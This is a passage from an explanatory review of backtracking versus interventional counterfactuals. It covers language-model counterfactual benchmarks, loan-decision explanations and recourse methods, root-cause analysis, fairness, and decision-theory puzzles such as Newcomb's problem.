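The backtracking model predicted participants' answers better than the intervention model, and adding memory of earlier answers improved both. In the best model, people carried each earlier answer forward with a probability of about two thirds. That model also reproduced the direction of the order effects. A typical probability of 58% for a participant's answer is not much better than guessing, but participants in the same group disagreed with one another, so even a perfect model of the group would often be wrong about individuals.

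In the best model, everyone backtracks, including the people who gave interventional answers. Those people, in this model, backtrack only one step, to an unobserved cause such as B's disobedience, so none of the facts they were asked about change. Navarre and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the difference between "failed" and "not operated". "Failed" points to a hidden fault in the component, while "not operated" leaves people to look for a cause among the visible parts.

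The data give this explanation only limited support. Stability, s, is almost exactly 1 in the best model but 0.29 in the backtracking model without memory, so it is not a reliable measure of how people think. The best model also gives A only a 59% chance of making B operate, although A always did so in the experiment's devices. Participants may have doubted the description, or letting this probability vary may just have helped the model fit. The models also treat every answer as yes or no, although participants could say "might".

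### What language-model tests measure

Much of the research on language models has tested whether they can carry out the three steps of Pearl's calculation. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, argue that many earlier tests left out abduction, the step of inferring hidden facts from what happened. One such test asked models to add 27 and 62 in base 9 instead of base 10. There is no hidden fact to infer, so a model can solve it as a new problem.

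Their own tests leave out a fact. In one, Ravi orders an office lunch. Each catering tray costs $68, with a 14% discount on the trays, plus a service fee per tray that the problem doesn't give. The total for 6 trays is $353.88. What would it have been for 11 trays, with everything else unchanged?

The discounted trays cost 6 × 68 × 0.86 = $350.88, so the fees came to $3, or 50 cents per tray. Eleven trays would have cost 11 × 68 × 0.86 + 11 × 0.50 = $648.78. A second version of the problem states the fee, so the solver doesn't need the first total at all. These are the percentages of correct answers:

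| Model | Fee stated | Fee hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.7 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.1 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 68.6 |

The researchers also tested models on short Python functions with a visible input and one or more hidden inputs. Each model saw the code and the output for one visible input, and had to work out the output for another. They report that accuracy for o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet was 25% to 40% lower when the models had to infer the hidden inputs than when they were given them.

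Part of that gap may come from a harder scoring rule. When several hidden values fit the same output, the model has to list every possible answer, whereas revealing the value leaves only one. The lunch problems don't have this complication, and most models still did clearly worse on them when the fee was hidden. Inferring the fee also takes extra arithmetic, so the gap doesn't measure abduction alone.

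The models' written reasoning shows more directly where they went wrong. Some tried every possible hidden value in turn. Others assumed a convenient value because the problem looked too complicated, or divided the problem into unnecessary cases. A judge model, o4-mini, scored the plan separately from the calculations. Larger Qwen models calculated more accurately but did not plan better.

Training helped, though the kind of training mattered. The researchers trained small Qwen models only on functions with short "if" branches. One method taught the models to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, and the other used reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers. The table shows the percentage of questions for which a model gave exactly the right set of answers with the hidden value concealed:

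| Model | Short branches | Long branches | Loops | Three hidden values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 13.9 | 28.2 | 3.3 | 17.9 |
| After imitation | 59.0 | 41.7 | 2.1 | 23.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 8.1 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 4.4 | 41.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6 | 59.0 | 46.9 | 58.8 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 74.4 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning transferred better than imitation to unfamiliar programs and, unlike imitation, improved performance on the lunch problems. Vashishtha and colleagues write that reasoning models such as o4-mini score less than half on counterfactual questions, but the table shows o4-mini scoring that low only when there are three hidden values. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are not reliable estimates for current models.

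*Counterfactual reasoning*, the study of in-context learning mentioned earlier, tests whether a network can learn the calculation at all. It trains small networks from scratch on sequences of numbers that follow the rule Y = βX + U. The slope β varies between sequences, so the network has to estimate it from the examples in the prompt. The prompt then points to one example and gives a new value of X. Suppose the slope is 2 and the example is X = 3, Y = 7. Then U is 1, and if X had been 5, Y would have been 11.

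All four main network types learned to do this. A transformer with GPT-2's design made the smallest errors and needed the fewest examples. A version without attention, the component that lets a transformer copy information from earlier in the prompt, didn't learn the task. With the total number of attention heads fixed at eight, networks with more layers did better, and so did networks trained on more varied data. The results show that this kind of network can carry a hidden value from one case to another.

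### Separating ability from interpretation

Neither study can show which reading a model adopts. In the Python functions, the visible input has no cause inside the program, and in the number sequences, X has its own background variable, as the worker's training did. Backtracking can therefore change only the input and reach the same answer as an intervention. The Python and lunch questions also include an instruction to keep everything else unchanged, which removes most of the ambiguity.

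The answers differ only if the model lets the hidden value change too. For example, it might reason that a customer who orders 11 trays probably gets free service, and answer $643.28. Given the instruction, the answer key would be right to mark that wrong. But if the question left out the instruction and the customer wanted to know what a bigger order would have been like, the same key would mark a reasonable backtracking answer as a failure of reasoning. Training a model on such a key could also strengthen an interventional default, although these experiments did not test that.

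The four devices from the order experiment would make a better test, because the antecedent has a cause that also affects the outcome by another route. For two of them, the readings give different answers about D, so the model's answer would show which reading it adopted. For the other two, the readings agree, so a wrong answer would show that the model had misunderstood the device. The tester could then replace "not operated" with "failed" or ask about A before D, since these changes affect people's answers. Each order would need a fresh conversation, because earlier answers remain in the model's context. The scoring should also include a category for replies such as "it depends on why B was off", which both answer keys would otherwise count as wrong.

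## Explaining a decision and advising how to change it

An applicant who is refused a loan might ask "What should I change to be approved?" or "What would have been different about me if I had been approved?" The first question is about the effects of something she could do, so it needs an interventional answer. Researchers call finding that answer algorithmic recourse. The second question is diagnostic and needs a backtracking answer, which starts from the approval and works back to what would have led to it.

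Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example with numbers. The applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The bank adds her salary to five times her balance and lends if the total reaches $225,000. Hers is $200,000. People in this example save 30% of their salary, plus or minus an amount that doesn't depend on salary:

balance := 0.3 × salary + other savings

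Her other savings are $2,500. They are a background variable, and her salary has a background variable of its own.

### What she should do

If she gets a raise of $10,000, her balance rises by $3,000 without further effort, and her total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000. She could instead add $5,000 to her balance, perhaps by borrowing from her family. Her salary stays the same because it doesn't depend on her balance, and the total is again $225,000.

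Karimi and colleagues recommend the set of interventions that leads to approval with the least effort. They measure effort by the size of each change relative to the feature's range, so the raise counts as about half as much effort as the deposit. But the deposit would be easier for an applicant whose salary is fixed and whose parents would give her the money, so the measure of effort has to reflect what she can actually do.

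The method was also tested on German Credit, a standard dataset of loan applicants. One 32-year-old man could get a better risk rating by waiting a year and borrowing $800 less. A method that ignored causal relations recommended waiting six years. Across 50 applicants with unfavourable ratings, the actions recommended by such methods scored higher on the cost function than the new method's, by an average of 39% with one type of classifier and 65% with another. The new method can't do worse on this measure, because it minimises the same cost over a wider choice of actions. The experiment therefore shows only how much the new method lowers the cost, and only if the cost function is right.

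### What an approved applicant would look like

Von Kügelgen and colleagues define an explanation as the most probable alternative features, given the desired outcome. Let x be her actual features, y the refusal and y* an approval. The explanation is the x* that maximises

P_B(x* | y*, x, y)

Suppose the backtracking conditional assigns one bell curve to her salary and one to her other savings, each centred on the actual value. We can take their standard deviations from Karimi and colleagues' simulated population, about $31,600 for salary and $2,500 for other savings. In the most probable alternative where she is approved, her salary is then $84,756 and her balance is $28,049.

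| | Salary | Balance | Bank's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Advice: get a raise | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |
| Advice: add to the balance | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Diagnosis | $84,756 | $28,049 | $225,000 |

If her employer won't give her a raise, the advice is to add to her balance, because advice depends on which actions are open to her. The diagnosis, which depends on which backgrounds are plausible, is still that she would have earned more. A salary $10,000 higher is only a third of a standard deviation away, while an extra $5,000 of other savings is two standard deviations away.

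The most probable alternative only just qualifies, because the bell curves give the smallest sufficient change the highest probability. On average, she earns about $106,000 and has about $35,000 in the bank in the alternatives where she is approved. If she wants to know what is typical of approved people like her, the average is a better answer.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also suggest keeping explanations short by naming only a few features that are very likely to have been different. More than 99% of the approved alternatives have a higher salary and more than 99% have a higher balance, but only 56% have more in other savings, so an explanation could name salary or balance, but not a habit of saving more than other people on the same pay. De Aguas and Jullum apply the same definition but let only chosen variables change. If only her other savings may change, the explanation is a balance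 of $30,000.

### Changing some features and freezing the rest

The most common method for explaining such decisions uses neither reading. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose finding the features closest to the applicant's own that would change the decision:

minimise d(x, x*) subject to f(x*) = y*

Here f is the bank's rule and d measures distance. The method can change one feature and leave the others unchanged, so possible explanations include a salary of $100,000 with the same balance, or a balance of $30,000 with the same salary.

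The first of these works poorly as both advice and diagnosis. If she really got a raise to $100,000, her balance would rise to $32,500 and she would qualify with $37,500 to spare, so the suggested raise is two and a half times as large as necessary. The diagnosis is far-fetched because someone who earns $100,000 and has only $25,000 in the bank must have other savings of −$5,000, three standard deviations below the applicant's actual figure.

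The advice can also fail altogether. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who learn that a higher rice paddy would improve their yield. If temperature falls by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, moving uphill may not help, because the paddy would also be colder. They prove that, in general, acting on such an explanation is guaranteed to produce the features it describes only if the changed features don't affect other features.

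Critics disagree about how to repair the method. In *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022), Sander Beckers argues for interventions. His objection, as von Kügelgen and colleagues (who include Beckers) summarise it, is that the method abandons the interventionist reading used by Pearl and the rest of the causal modelling tradition. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells an applicant to earn $5,000 more. The explanation predicts the new decision correctly only if it includes the effect of the extra income on her savings. Others, including Mahajan and colleagues (2019) and Crupi and colleagues (2022), object that the method ignores violations of causal laws. Their alternatives allow only combinations of features that the laws would produce. Von Kügelgen and colleagues regard this as an unstated form of backtracking.

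For recourse, von Kügelgen and colleagues accept Beckers's objection. They defend backtracking for people who want to understand, diagnose or contest a decision, partly because it stays closer to the classifier's training data. They add that this data alone can't identify interventional counterfactuals, but it doesn't supply a backtracking conditional either.

Freezing the other features does suit complaints about data-entry errors. Suppose a clerk typed $25,000 when the applicant's balance was $30,000. Correcting the form changes nothing else about her, so the bank can rerun its rule with only that entry changed, and it doesn't need a causal model to do so.

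### BRACE

Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, combine closeness of features with closeness of backgrounds. Their method, BRACE (Backtracking Recourse and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations), minimises

d_X(x, x*) + λ d_U(u, u*)

subject to the desired decision and the unchanged causal equations. The first distance adds up the changes in features, which favours changing few of them. The second is the ordinary straight-line distance between backgrounds. If λ = 0, BRACE reduces to the method of Wachter and colleagues. As λ grows without limit, it approaches the deep backtracking method of Kladny and colleagues.

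We can apply BRACE to the loan by dividing every change by the standard deviation of the corresponding feature, as Fatemi and colleagues do:

| λ | Salary | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $75,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 | $81,370 | $28,730 |
| No limit | $82,220 | $28,560 |

(The last row differs from the diagnosis above because it measures changes in other savings against the larger standard deviation of the whole balance.)

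The middle row shows the result she needs but not the actions that would produce it. A raise of $6,370 would add about $1,910 to her balance, so she would also have to deposit about $1,820. Someone has to work out these actions from the causal model before the explanation can be used as advice.

Fatemi and colleagues tested BRACE on two German Credit applicants. The first was a 24-year-old woman who wanted to borrow $4,308 over 48 months. Each method proposed features that would make her low-risk:

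| Method | Age | Loan | Months | Monthly payment | Change in payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | 24 | $4,308 | 48 | $89.75 | – |
| Wachter and colleagues | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131.3 | +46% |
| Causal recourse | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131.3 | +46% |
| BRACE, λ = 1 | 24 | $4,087 | 33.0 | $123.8 | +38% |
| BRACE, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 | $112.2 | +25% |
| Deep backtracking | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 | $76.4 | −15% |

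They argue that an explanation is less actionable the further its monthly payment is from the original, and conclude that BRACE is more actionable than causal recourse and the method of Wachter and colleagues. They don't give the payment for deep backtracking, but it can be calculated from their figures and is the closest to the original. The same is true for their second applicant, a man who wanted $14,027 over 60 months. His payment rises by 21% under deep backtracking and by 50% to 64% under the other methods. However, comparing payments misses a good reason to reject deep backtracking as advice, which is that it also requires both applicants to be several years older.

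The comparison with causal recourse is also doubtful. In their own German Credit experiment, Karimi and colleagues assumed an applicant couldn't set the length of the loan directly. The causal recourse row changes only the length, so it can't have included that restriction. Its impractical advice may come from the missing restriction rather than from using interventions.

Fatemi and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions and for the same distance between backgrounds, some value of λ gives features at least as close to the original ones as causal recourse does. The proof measures the effort an action takes by how far the features move. In the loan example, the $3,000 that follows automatically from a raise would count as extra effort, although it requires none and makes approval easier.

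BRACE has a clearer advantage in computation. Causal recourse may have to consider every subset of features as a set of interventions, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. BRACE instead solves one optimisation problem, though this can also be hard for complex classifiers. BRACE's answers were also fairly stable when Fatemi and colleagues added noise to the causal equation for loan size. Three runs for the first applicant gave loans between $3,572 and $3,839, compared with $3,736 without noise. The versions of BRACE and causal recourse compared in these tests both need the full causal equations and assume no hidden common causes.

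### Finding the root cause of an outlier

Engineers looking for the cause of an unusual event also backtrack, often without using the word. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (2019) starts from a known causal graph and divides responsibility for an outlier among the variables upstream of it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Budhathoki and colleagues that does this by changing background values and keeping the equations:

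1. Infer the actual background from the observed facts.
2. Hold some background variables at their actual values and redraw the others from the prior.
3. Compute the probability of an outcome at least as extreme as the actual one.
4. Repeat this for every set of fixed variables, and average how much fixing each one adds. (This average is its Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a total among contributors.)

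The applicant's total of $200,000 illustrates the calculation, though it is not really an outlier. We treat salaries in the simulated population as a bell curve centered on $100,000.

| Fixed at her actual value | Probability of a total this low |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% |
| Other savings | 21% |
| Salary | 84% |
| Both | 100% |

Fixing her salary makes a low total much more likely, whether or not her other savings are already fixed. On a logarithmic scale, salary accounts for 102% of the result and other savings for −2%. The share for other savings is negative because they are above average, which makes a low total slightly less likely overall.

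This method keeps every equation, so it can't detect that one has failed. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) points out that Budhathoki and colleagues assume the outlier doesn't come from the causal links themselves. It also allows the strengths of those links to change. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) argues that earlier methods mainly show where an anomaly began, not how. It models faulty measurements separately from changes in the process. In the loan case, this would distinguish a clerk who recorded the wrong balance from an applicant who stopped saving.

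### Fairness without changing a person's race

An applicant who suspects discrimination may ask whether the bank would have approved her if her race had been different. The interventional reading sets race directly and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) doubt that this always makes sense. Census categories such as race, ethnicity and birthplace are often used to define one another, so it may be impossible to change one without changing the others. It can also be unclear what an intervention on race would refer to.

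A backtracking counterfactual can explain how a person might have been approved with her protected trait held fixed. Background variables that she could change get new values from the prior, and the others keep their actual values. Her "opportunity" is the distribution of her changeable features in the histories where she is approved. Her "effort" is the distance between her current features and that distribution.

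Their example is an employer, but a bank could do the same. Suppose it approves everyone in the majority group, but approves others only if their qualifications are above average. Qualifications follow the same standard bell curve in both groups. The average qualification among the approved alternatives of someone in the minority is then 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, while for someone in the majority it is exactly the mean. This gap shows unequal opportunity, and calculating it doesn't require imagining a change of race.

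Bynum and colleagues compared models that used different features in simulated hiring data. Any model that avoided age and age-related circumstances gave individuals equal opportunity when qualifications were balanced across age groups, but no model did when one qualification depended on age-related circumstances. Even random decisions would have failed, because approved people in each group would still have had their group's usual qualifications. The researchers found a similar pattern in data on law students, where every model failed when they counted admission test scores as part of opportunity, including one that met an interventional standard of fairness.

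A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the decision rule is unfair. The cause may be unequal access to education or training, which changing the rule wouldn't remove. The result also depends on a moral judgement about which features count as part of a person's opportunity. The test doesn't answer the applicant's original question about race, either. Bynum and colleagues present it as a way to answer a fundamentally different question that addresses many of the same concerns.

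### When an applicant reads a diagnosis as advice

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) warns that explanations based only on associations may mislead users into thinking they have causal insight. A backtracking diagnosis uses a causal model, but an applicant can still misread it. Suppose the bank shortens the diagnosis to "If you had been approved, your balance would have been about $28,000." This is true of the most probable approved alternative, but in that alternative her salary is higher too. If she only deposits $3,000 to reach that balance, her total is 75,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $215,000, and the bank refuses her again.

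The remedy is to state what she can do about each feature. Karimi and colleagues distinguish features that can't change (such as race), features that can change only through something else (such as a credit score), and features that a person can act on directly (such as a bank balance). An explanation should say which kind each feature is and what else would differ along with it. If it recommends an action, it should give the result expected once all of that action's effects are included, and say that the advice assumes the bank will keep the same rule until she reapplies. If nothing she can do would be enough, it should tell her.

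For this applicant, the bank could write: "Approved applicants like you would most likely earn about $85,000 and have about $28,000 saved. But on your present salary, you would need to raise your balance to $30,000."

Some advice also depends more on the causal model than other advice. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the full causal model. If the applicant saves 10% of a $10,000 raise instead of 30%, her total reaches only $215,000. The $5,000 deposit works whatever her savings rate, provided the money is still in her account when she reapplies.

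## Questions about an agent's own action

An agent, human or artificial, can ask what would have happened if it had acted differently. The interventional and backtracking readings of this question can lead to different conclusions about whether the agent's choice was a mistake. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem

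*Contingent free choice* (Fourny, 2019) gives a common version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He was right about all 1,000 earlier players. The agent knows all this, but not what he predicted about her.

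One argument for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so get $1 million, while people who take both boxes get $1,000. The argument for taking both is that the money is either in the opaque box or not, and either way the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

Fourny traces the disagreement to two counterfactuals. One-boxers assume that if the agent had chosen differently, the prediction would still have been correct, while two-boxers assume that it would have stayed the same and so would have been wrong. Gallow points out in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that many people can hear both as true. Suppose you took both boxes and left with $1,000. It sounds right that if you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and you would be a millionaire. But it also sounds right that you would have got nothing, because the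 predictor had already left that box empty.

### The same choice in hindsight

A small model with invented numbers shows how the two answers differ. Let D be the agent's disposition to take either one box or both. The predictor reads D perfectly. The agent then acts on D unless a slip, S, makes her do the opposite.

- Prediction := D
- Action := D if S = 0, and the other option if S = 1
- Payoff := $1,000,000 if the prediction was one box, plus $1,000 if the action is to take both

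The agent took both boxes, did not slip and got $1,000. What would she have got if she had taken one box?

To compute the interventional counterfactual, we infer that D was "both" and S was 0, replace the equation for the action with "one box", and leave D unchanged. The opaque box is still empty, so she gets $0.

The backtracking calculation keeps the equation for the action, so either D or S must have been different. (If both had been different, she would have slipped from one box to two.) Suppose the backtracking conditional changes D with probability 0.1 and S with probability 0.001, independently:

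| What differs | Probability before rescaling | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition only | 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.0999 | $1,000,000 |
| Slip only | 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 | $0 |

The total is 0.1008, so the probability that her disposition was different is 0.0999 / 0.1008, or 99.1%. Her expected payoff is about $991,000.

Swapping the two numbers gives her a stable disposition but makes her slip easily. A different disposition then has weight 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, and a slip has weight 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.0999. The probability of a different disposition falls to 0.0009 / 0.1008, or 0.89%, and her expected payoff is about $8,900. That is still more than the $1,000 she got, although she would almost certainly have got nothing.

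For a language-model agent, D could be its trained weights and S the randomness in how it picks each token. Whether the agent should regret taking both boxes then depends on whether we imagine different training or a different random draw.

### Deciding in advance

An agent that hasn't acted yet needs to predict what would happen if it took each option. It doesn't need a counterfactual about the past, because there is no actual choice to contradict. There are two candidates for the probability it should use in the prediction.

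Evidential decision theory conditions on the act, using P(outcome | act), while causal decision theory intervenes on it, using P(outcome | do(act)). Under both theories, the agent chooses the option with the highest expected value.

Suppose half of all players are disposed to take one box, and players act against their disposition 1% of the time. Then 99% of those who take one box have the one-box disposition and find the million, compared with 1% of those who take both. An intervention on the act gives no evidence about the player's disposition, so the chance of finding the million stays at 50% whether the intervention sets the act to taking one box or both.

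| Expected payoff | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The causal figures always differ by exactly $1,000, whatever share of players has the one-box disposition.

These probabilities describe a population of players, whereas the backtracking conditional describes how one player's history might have differed. An agent with a stable disposition can accept that she would probably have got nothing if she had taken one box, and still calculate an evidential figure of $990,000 for the next player. The hindsight and evidential figures are the same if the backtracking conditional ignores the actual background, because backtracking then reduces to conditioning. Hindsight also changes the interventional answer, as it does in the firing squad example. The agent's interventional figure for taking one box falls from $500,000 to $0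 once she knows that the opaque box was empty.

Evidential theorists argue that their agents leave rich and that causal agents can predict this. Causal theorists reply that the predictor offered the two groups different boxes. Among players who faced a full box, those who took both boxes left with more than those who took one, and the same is true among players who faced an empty box. A friend who could see inside the box would tell the agent to take both, whether it was full or empty.

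Evidential decision theorists can reply that the friend knows something the agent doesn't. If the agent knew the contents too, she should also take both under evidential decision theory. But without that knowledge, her choice is the best evidence she has about them. This reply is consistent, but it awkwardly implies that an evidential agent would pay to stop the friend from telling her the contents, because she expects to do worse once she knows them.

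Causal theorists also cannot rely only on the argument that an action is better either way. A student could reason that she shouldn't study, because she would have more fun not studying whether she passes or fails. Both theories reject this reasoning, because studying makes passing more likely. The causal argument therefore needs the premise that the agent's choice does not influence what is in the box. Evidential theorists accept this premise but deny that influence is what matters.

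### The smoking lesion

The causal answer is more popular in the smoking lesion problem. In the version in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022), a gene makes people more likely to smoke and to get cancer, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. The question is whether someone who enjoys smoking should give it up.

Suppose 20% of people have the gene. Of these, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer. Of the rest, 20% smoke and 5% get cancer. Half of all smokers then have the gene, compared with about 6% of non-smokers.

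| | Smoking | Not smoking |
|---|---|---|
| P(cancer \| act) | 27.5% | 7.6% |
| P(cancer \| do(act)) | 14% | 14% |

Applied naively, evidential decision theory implies that she should stop smoking to avoid cancer. But stopping would only remove a sign that she has the gene, so causal decision theory implies that she should keep smoking, since she enjoys it.

The philosopher Ellery Eells replied on behalf of evidential theorists with the tickle defence. If the gene works by making people want a cigarette, the agent can notice the desire before she decides. Once she takes the desire into account, she learns nothing more about the gene from smoking. In the example, someone who knew she had the gene would put her risk at 50% whether or not she smoked. Richard Jeffrey similarly proposed that an agent should evaluate acts by supposing that she has already decided. Vassend says that, from a causal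 theorist's point of view, both proposals amount to holding fixed the variables that create a misleading correlation.

The defence depends on the agent noticing the desire. If the gene affected her choice in a way she couldn't detect, the correlation would remain. The defence can also prove too much. An agent in Newcomb's problem who could observe her own disposition would already know what the predictor had done, so her act would be no further evidence about the box's contents. She should then take both boxes under evidential decision theory, as she should under causal decision theory.

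Vassend argues that the theories also differ in ordinary situations with no predictor or lesion. Sometimes the best act has no influence on the outcome the agent wants, but he argues that such an act is never optimal under evidential decision theory. He also warns that the difference between the theories disappears if each side may justify its probabilities however it likes.

### Which theory pays better

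People who claim that one decision theory "wins" usually don't define winning. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, tries to define it by writing both problems as structural equations. An agent is one setting of the background variables, and a population is a probability distribution over such settings. The model includes one variable for the decision theory an agent follows and another for its beliefs about the world.

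In the smoking problem, the theory and beliefs of agents who strictly follow either theory completely determine whether they smoke, so the gene can affect their choice only by affecting one of those. If it affects neither, the correlation between the gene and smoking must come from people who don't follow either theory, and an agent who decides by calculation has reason to doubt that the correlation applies to her.

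Sjölander scores a decision theory by the average payoff if a policymaker could make the whole population follow it, for example through education. Suppose agents have the correct beliefs their theory needs, and the theory affects payoffs only through what people do. Then causal decision theory scores at least as well as evidential decision theory. A new proposal, personal decision theory, scores at least as well as any theory. Under this theory, each agent should maximise her own counterfactual payoff, not the population average.

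Suppose 60% of people would be happier smoking and 40% would be happier not smoking. Causal decision theory, as Sjölander defines it, has everyone smoke, which suits 60% of them. Personal decision theory has each person make the choice that suits them, but it assumes they know how they would respond to each option, while causal agents know only the average response. A causal agent with the same knowledge of herself could make the same choice, so personal decision theory's advantage comes partly from the extra information.

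In Newcomb's problem, the theory can affect the payoff in another way, because the predictor may detect which theory an agent follows. Let x be the small sum and z the large one. Let p₁ be the probability that the predictor expects two boxes if everyone follows causal decision theory, and p₂ the probability if everyone follows evidential decision theory. Causal agents take both boxes and evidential agents take one, provided the predictor is accurate enough. The average payoffs are:

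- Causal: x + z(1 − p₁)
- Evidential: z(1 − p₂)

Causal decision theory has the higher average if p₁ − p₂ < x/z. With x = $1,000 and z = $1,000,000, x/z is 0.001. Evidential decision theory therefore scores better if switching the population to causal decision theory makes a two-box prediction more likely by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

Δ is a causal effect, so a good record of predictions doesn't show that it is large. In a comment on *Decision theory*, an essay about using Pearl's networks to design agents, a reader imagines a predictor who looks only at a coloured dot on each player's forehead. A red dot marks people with a brain fault that makes them always say "one box", and everyone else has a blue dot and has always taken both boxes. The predictor has a perfect record, but teaching people a new decision theory would not change their dots, so Δ is zero and causal decision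 theory scores $1,000 more.

Sjölander also considers agents who take both boxes with some probability p. If q(p) is the probability that the predictor expects two boxes, Sjölander proposes that the best p between 0 and 1 is where the slope of q equals x/z. For instance, if q(p) = p², p should be 0.0005. This works only if q gets steeper as p rises. If q gets flatter, the same condition gives the worst value of p, and the best is 0 or 1.

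The score doesn't determine what an agent should do once the boxes are filled. A causal theorist can agree that education before the prediction should make people one-boxers, because that would cause the predictor to leave them a million. The theorist can still hold that a player facing boxes that are already filled should take both.

### When the agent is deterministic

Causal decision theory tells an agent to hold fixed whatever her choice does not influence. That seems to include both the distant past and the laws of nature. But under determinism, as in Dorr's example of the extra blink, a different choice would need a different past or different laws. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, sets out the puzzle as four plausible claims about an agent who in fact chose option a:

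1. If she hadn't chosen a, no law of nature would have been broken.
2. If she hadn't chosen a, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. If she hadn't chosen a, something would have been different.
4. If two things would have been true had she not chosen a, so would anything that they jointly guarantee.

Under determinism, unbroken laws and the same initial conditions guarantee every fact, including that she chose *a*. So claims 1, 2 and 4 together imply that nothing would have been different, which contradicts claim 3.

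Lewis gave up the first claim by allowing a small miracle, and Dorr gives up the second by allowing a slightly different past. Dorr does not present his counterfactuals as a guide to what an agent controls, but the philosopher Barry Loewer does connect such counterfactuals, which he calls "decision conditionals", to control. They hold the large-scale past fixed and let microscopic details vary. As Gallow describes this family of views, an agent has some influence over the past, but only in ways too small to matter in ordinary decisions.

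Arif Ahmed designed bets in which they do matter. In Gallow's version, the agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and never broken, and that the initial conditions were c. One pair of bets is on whether the laws hold. Another pair, with the same payoffs, is on whether the initial conditions were c.

| | The laws hold / the past was c | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

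Bet a looks obviously better, because the agent is certain to get $10 from it and $1 from b. Evidential decision theory recommends it. But causal decision theory, combined with Lewis's view, recommends b in this bet on the laws. If the agent takes a, she gets $10, but had she taken b, there would have been a miracle and she would have got $11. If she takes b, she gets $1, but had she taken a, there would have been a miracle and she would have got $0. Bet b therefore comes out $1 ahead in both cases.

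Lewis's view gives the sensible answer for the bet on the past, because it holds the initial conditions fixed. A causal theorist who lets the past vary has the reverse problem. She correctly chooses a when betting on the laws, but chooses b when betting on the past.

Some defenders have changed causal decision theory to avoid these results. Others, such as James Joyce, deny that the bets are genuine decisions, and Dorr doubts that our intuitions about such strange cases are reliable. These replies make the results less of a problem for the theory but don't explain why it goes wrong.

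Gallow instead changes how we evaluate the counterfactuals, using a causal model that correctly represents what influences what. For the bet on the laws, the model has variables for the choice, for whether a miracle occurs and for the winnings. The choice does not influence whether a miracle occurs, so we set the choice to b, keep "no miracle" fixed and get $1. The same method gives $1 for b in the bet on the past, so a is the better bet in both cases.

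The claim that the choice has no influence on whether a miracle occurs needs an argument, since anyone can draw a model without an arrow from one to the other. Gallow's test considers possibilities not too different from the real one. The choice has an influence only if each value of the choice (alone or with other variables) settles whether a miracle occurs, and different values settle it differently. The agent actually chose a without a miracle. If we imagine alternatives in Lewis's way, she could also have chosen a in a slightly different manner, which would have required a miracle, so choosing a doesn't settle whether one occurs. If we imagine alternatives in Dorr's way, none contains a miracle, so the choice makes no difference.

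The first three claims are now true and the fourth is false. Gallow requires that the variables in a model can vary independently, so no correct model can contain the choice, the laws and the initial conditions together, because the laws and initial conditions leave only one possible choice. Gallow also requires, for a separate reason, that variables don't overlap. Suppose a die has landed on 5. If a model had one variable for "high" and another for "odd", we would have to say either that the die would still have been odd had it not been high, or that it would still have been high had it not been odd, and neither seems true.

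As a result, the theory leaves some questions unanswered. Suppose both bets are on the single proposition that the laws hold and the past was c. No permitted model covers this proposition, so the theory can't be used to choose between the bets. Gallow argues that the right choice is unclear here anyway, because an agent may control a combination without controlling either part. Someone who decides whether to flip a coin can't choose whether it lands heads or tails, but can prevent both outcomes by not flipping it.

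The coin example is convincing, but the verdict on the bet is less so. The agent is still certain that a would pay her $10 and b would pay her $1. It is strange that her choice should be obvious in the two separate bets but unclear when she is equally certain of both facts together. An evidential theorist has no trouble with any of the three cases.

### Causes or counterfactuals

The same need to choose a reading lies behind a dispute about whether decision theory concerns causes at all. Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that agents should use counterfactuals and that this "counterfactual decision theory" is better than causal decision theory. Gallow replies that causal decision theory was counterfactual from the start. An early version, from Robert Stalnaker and from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, scores an act like this:

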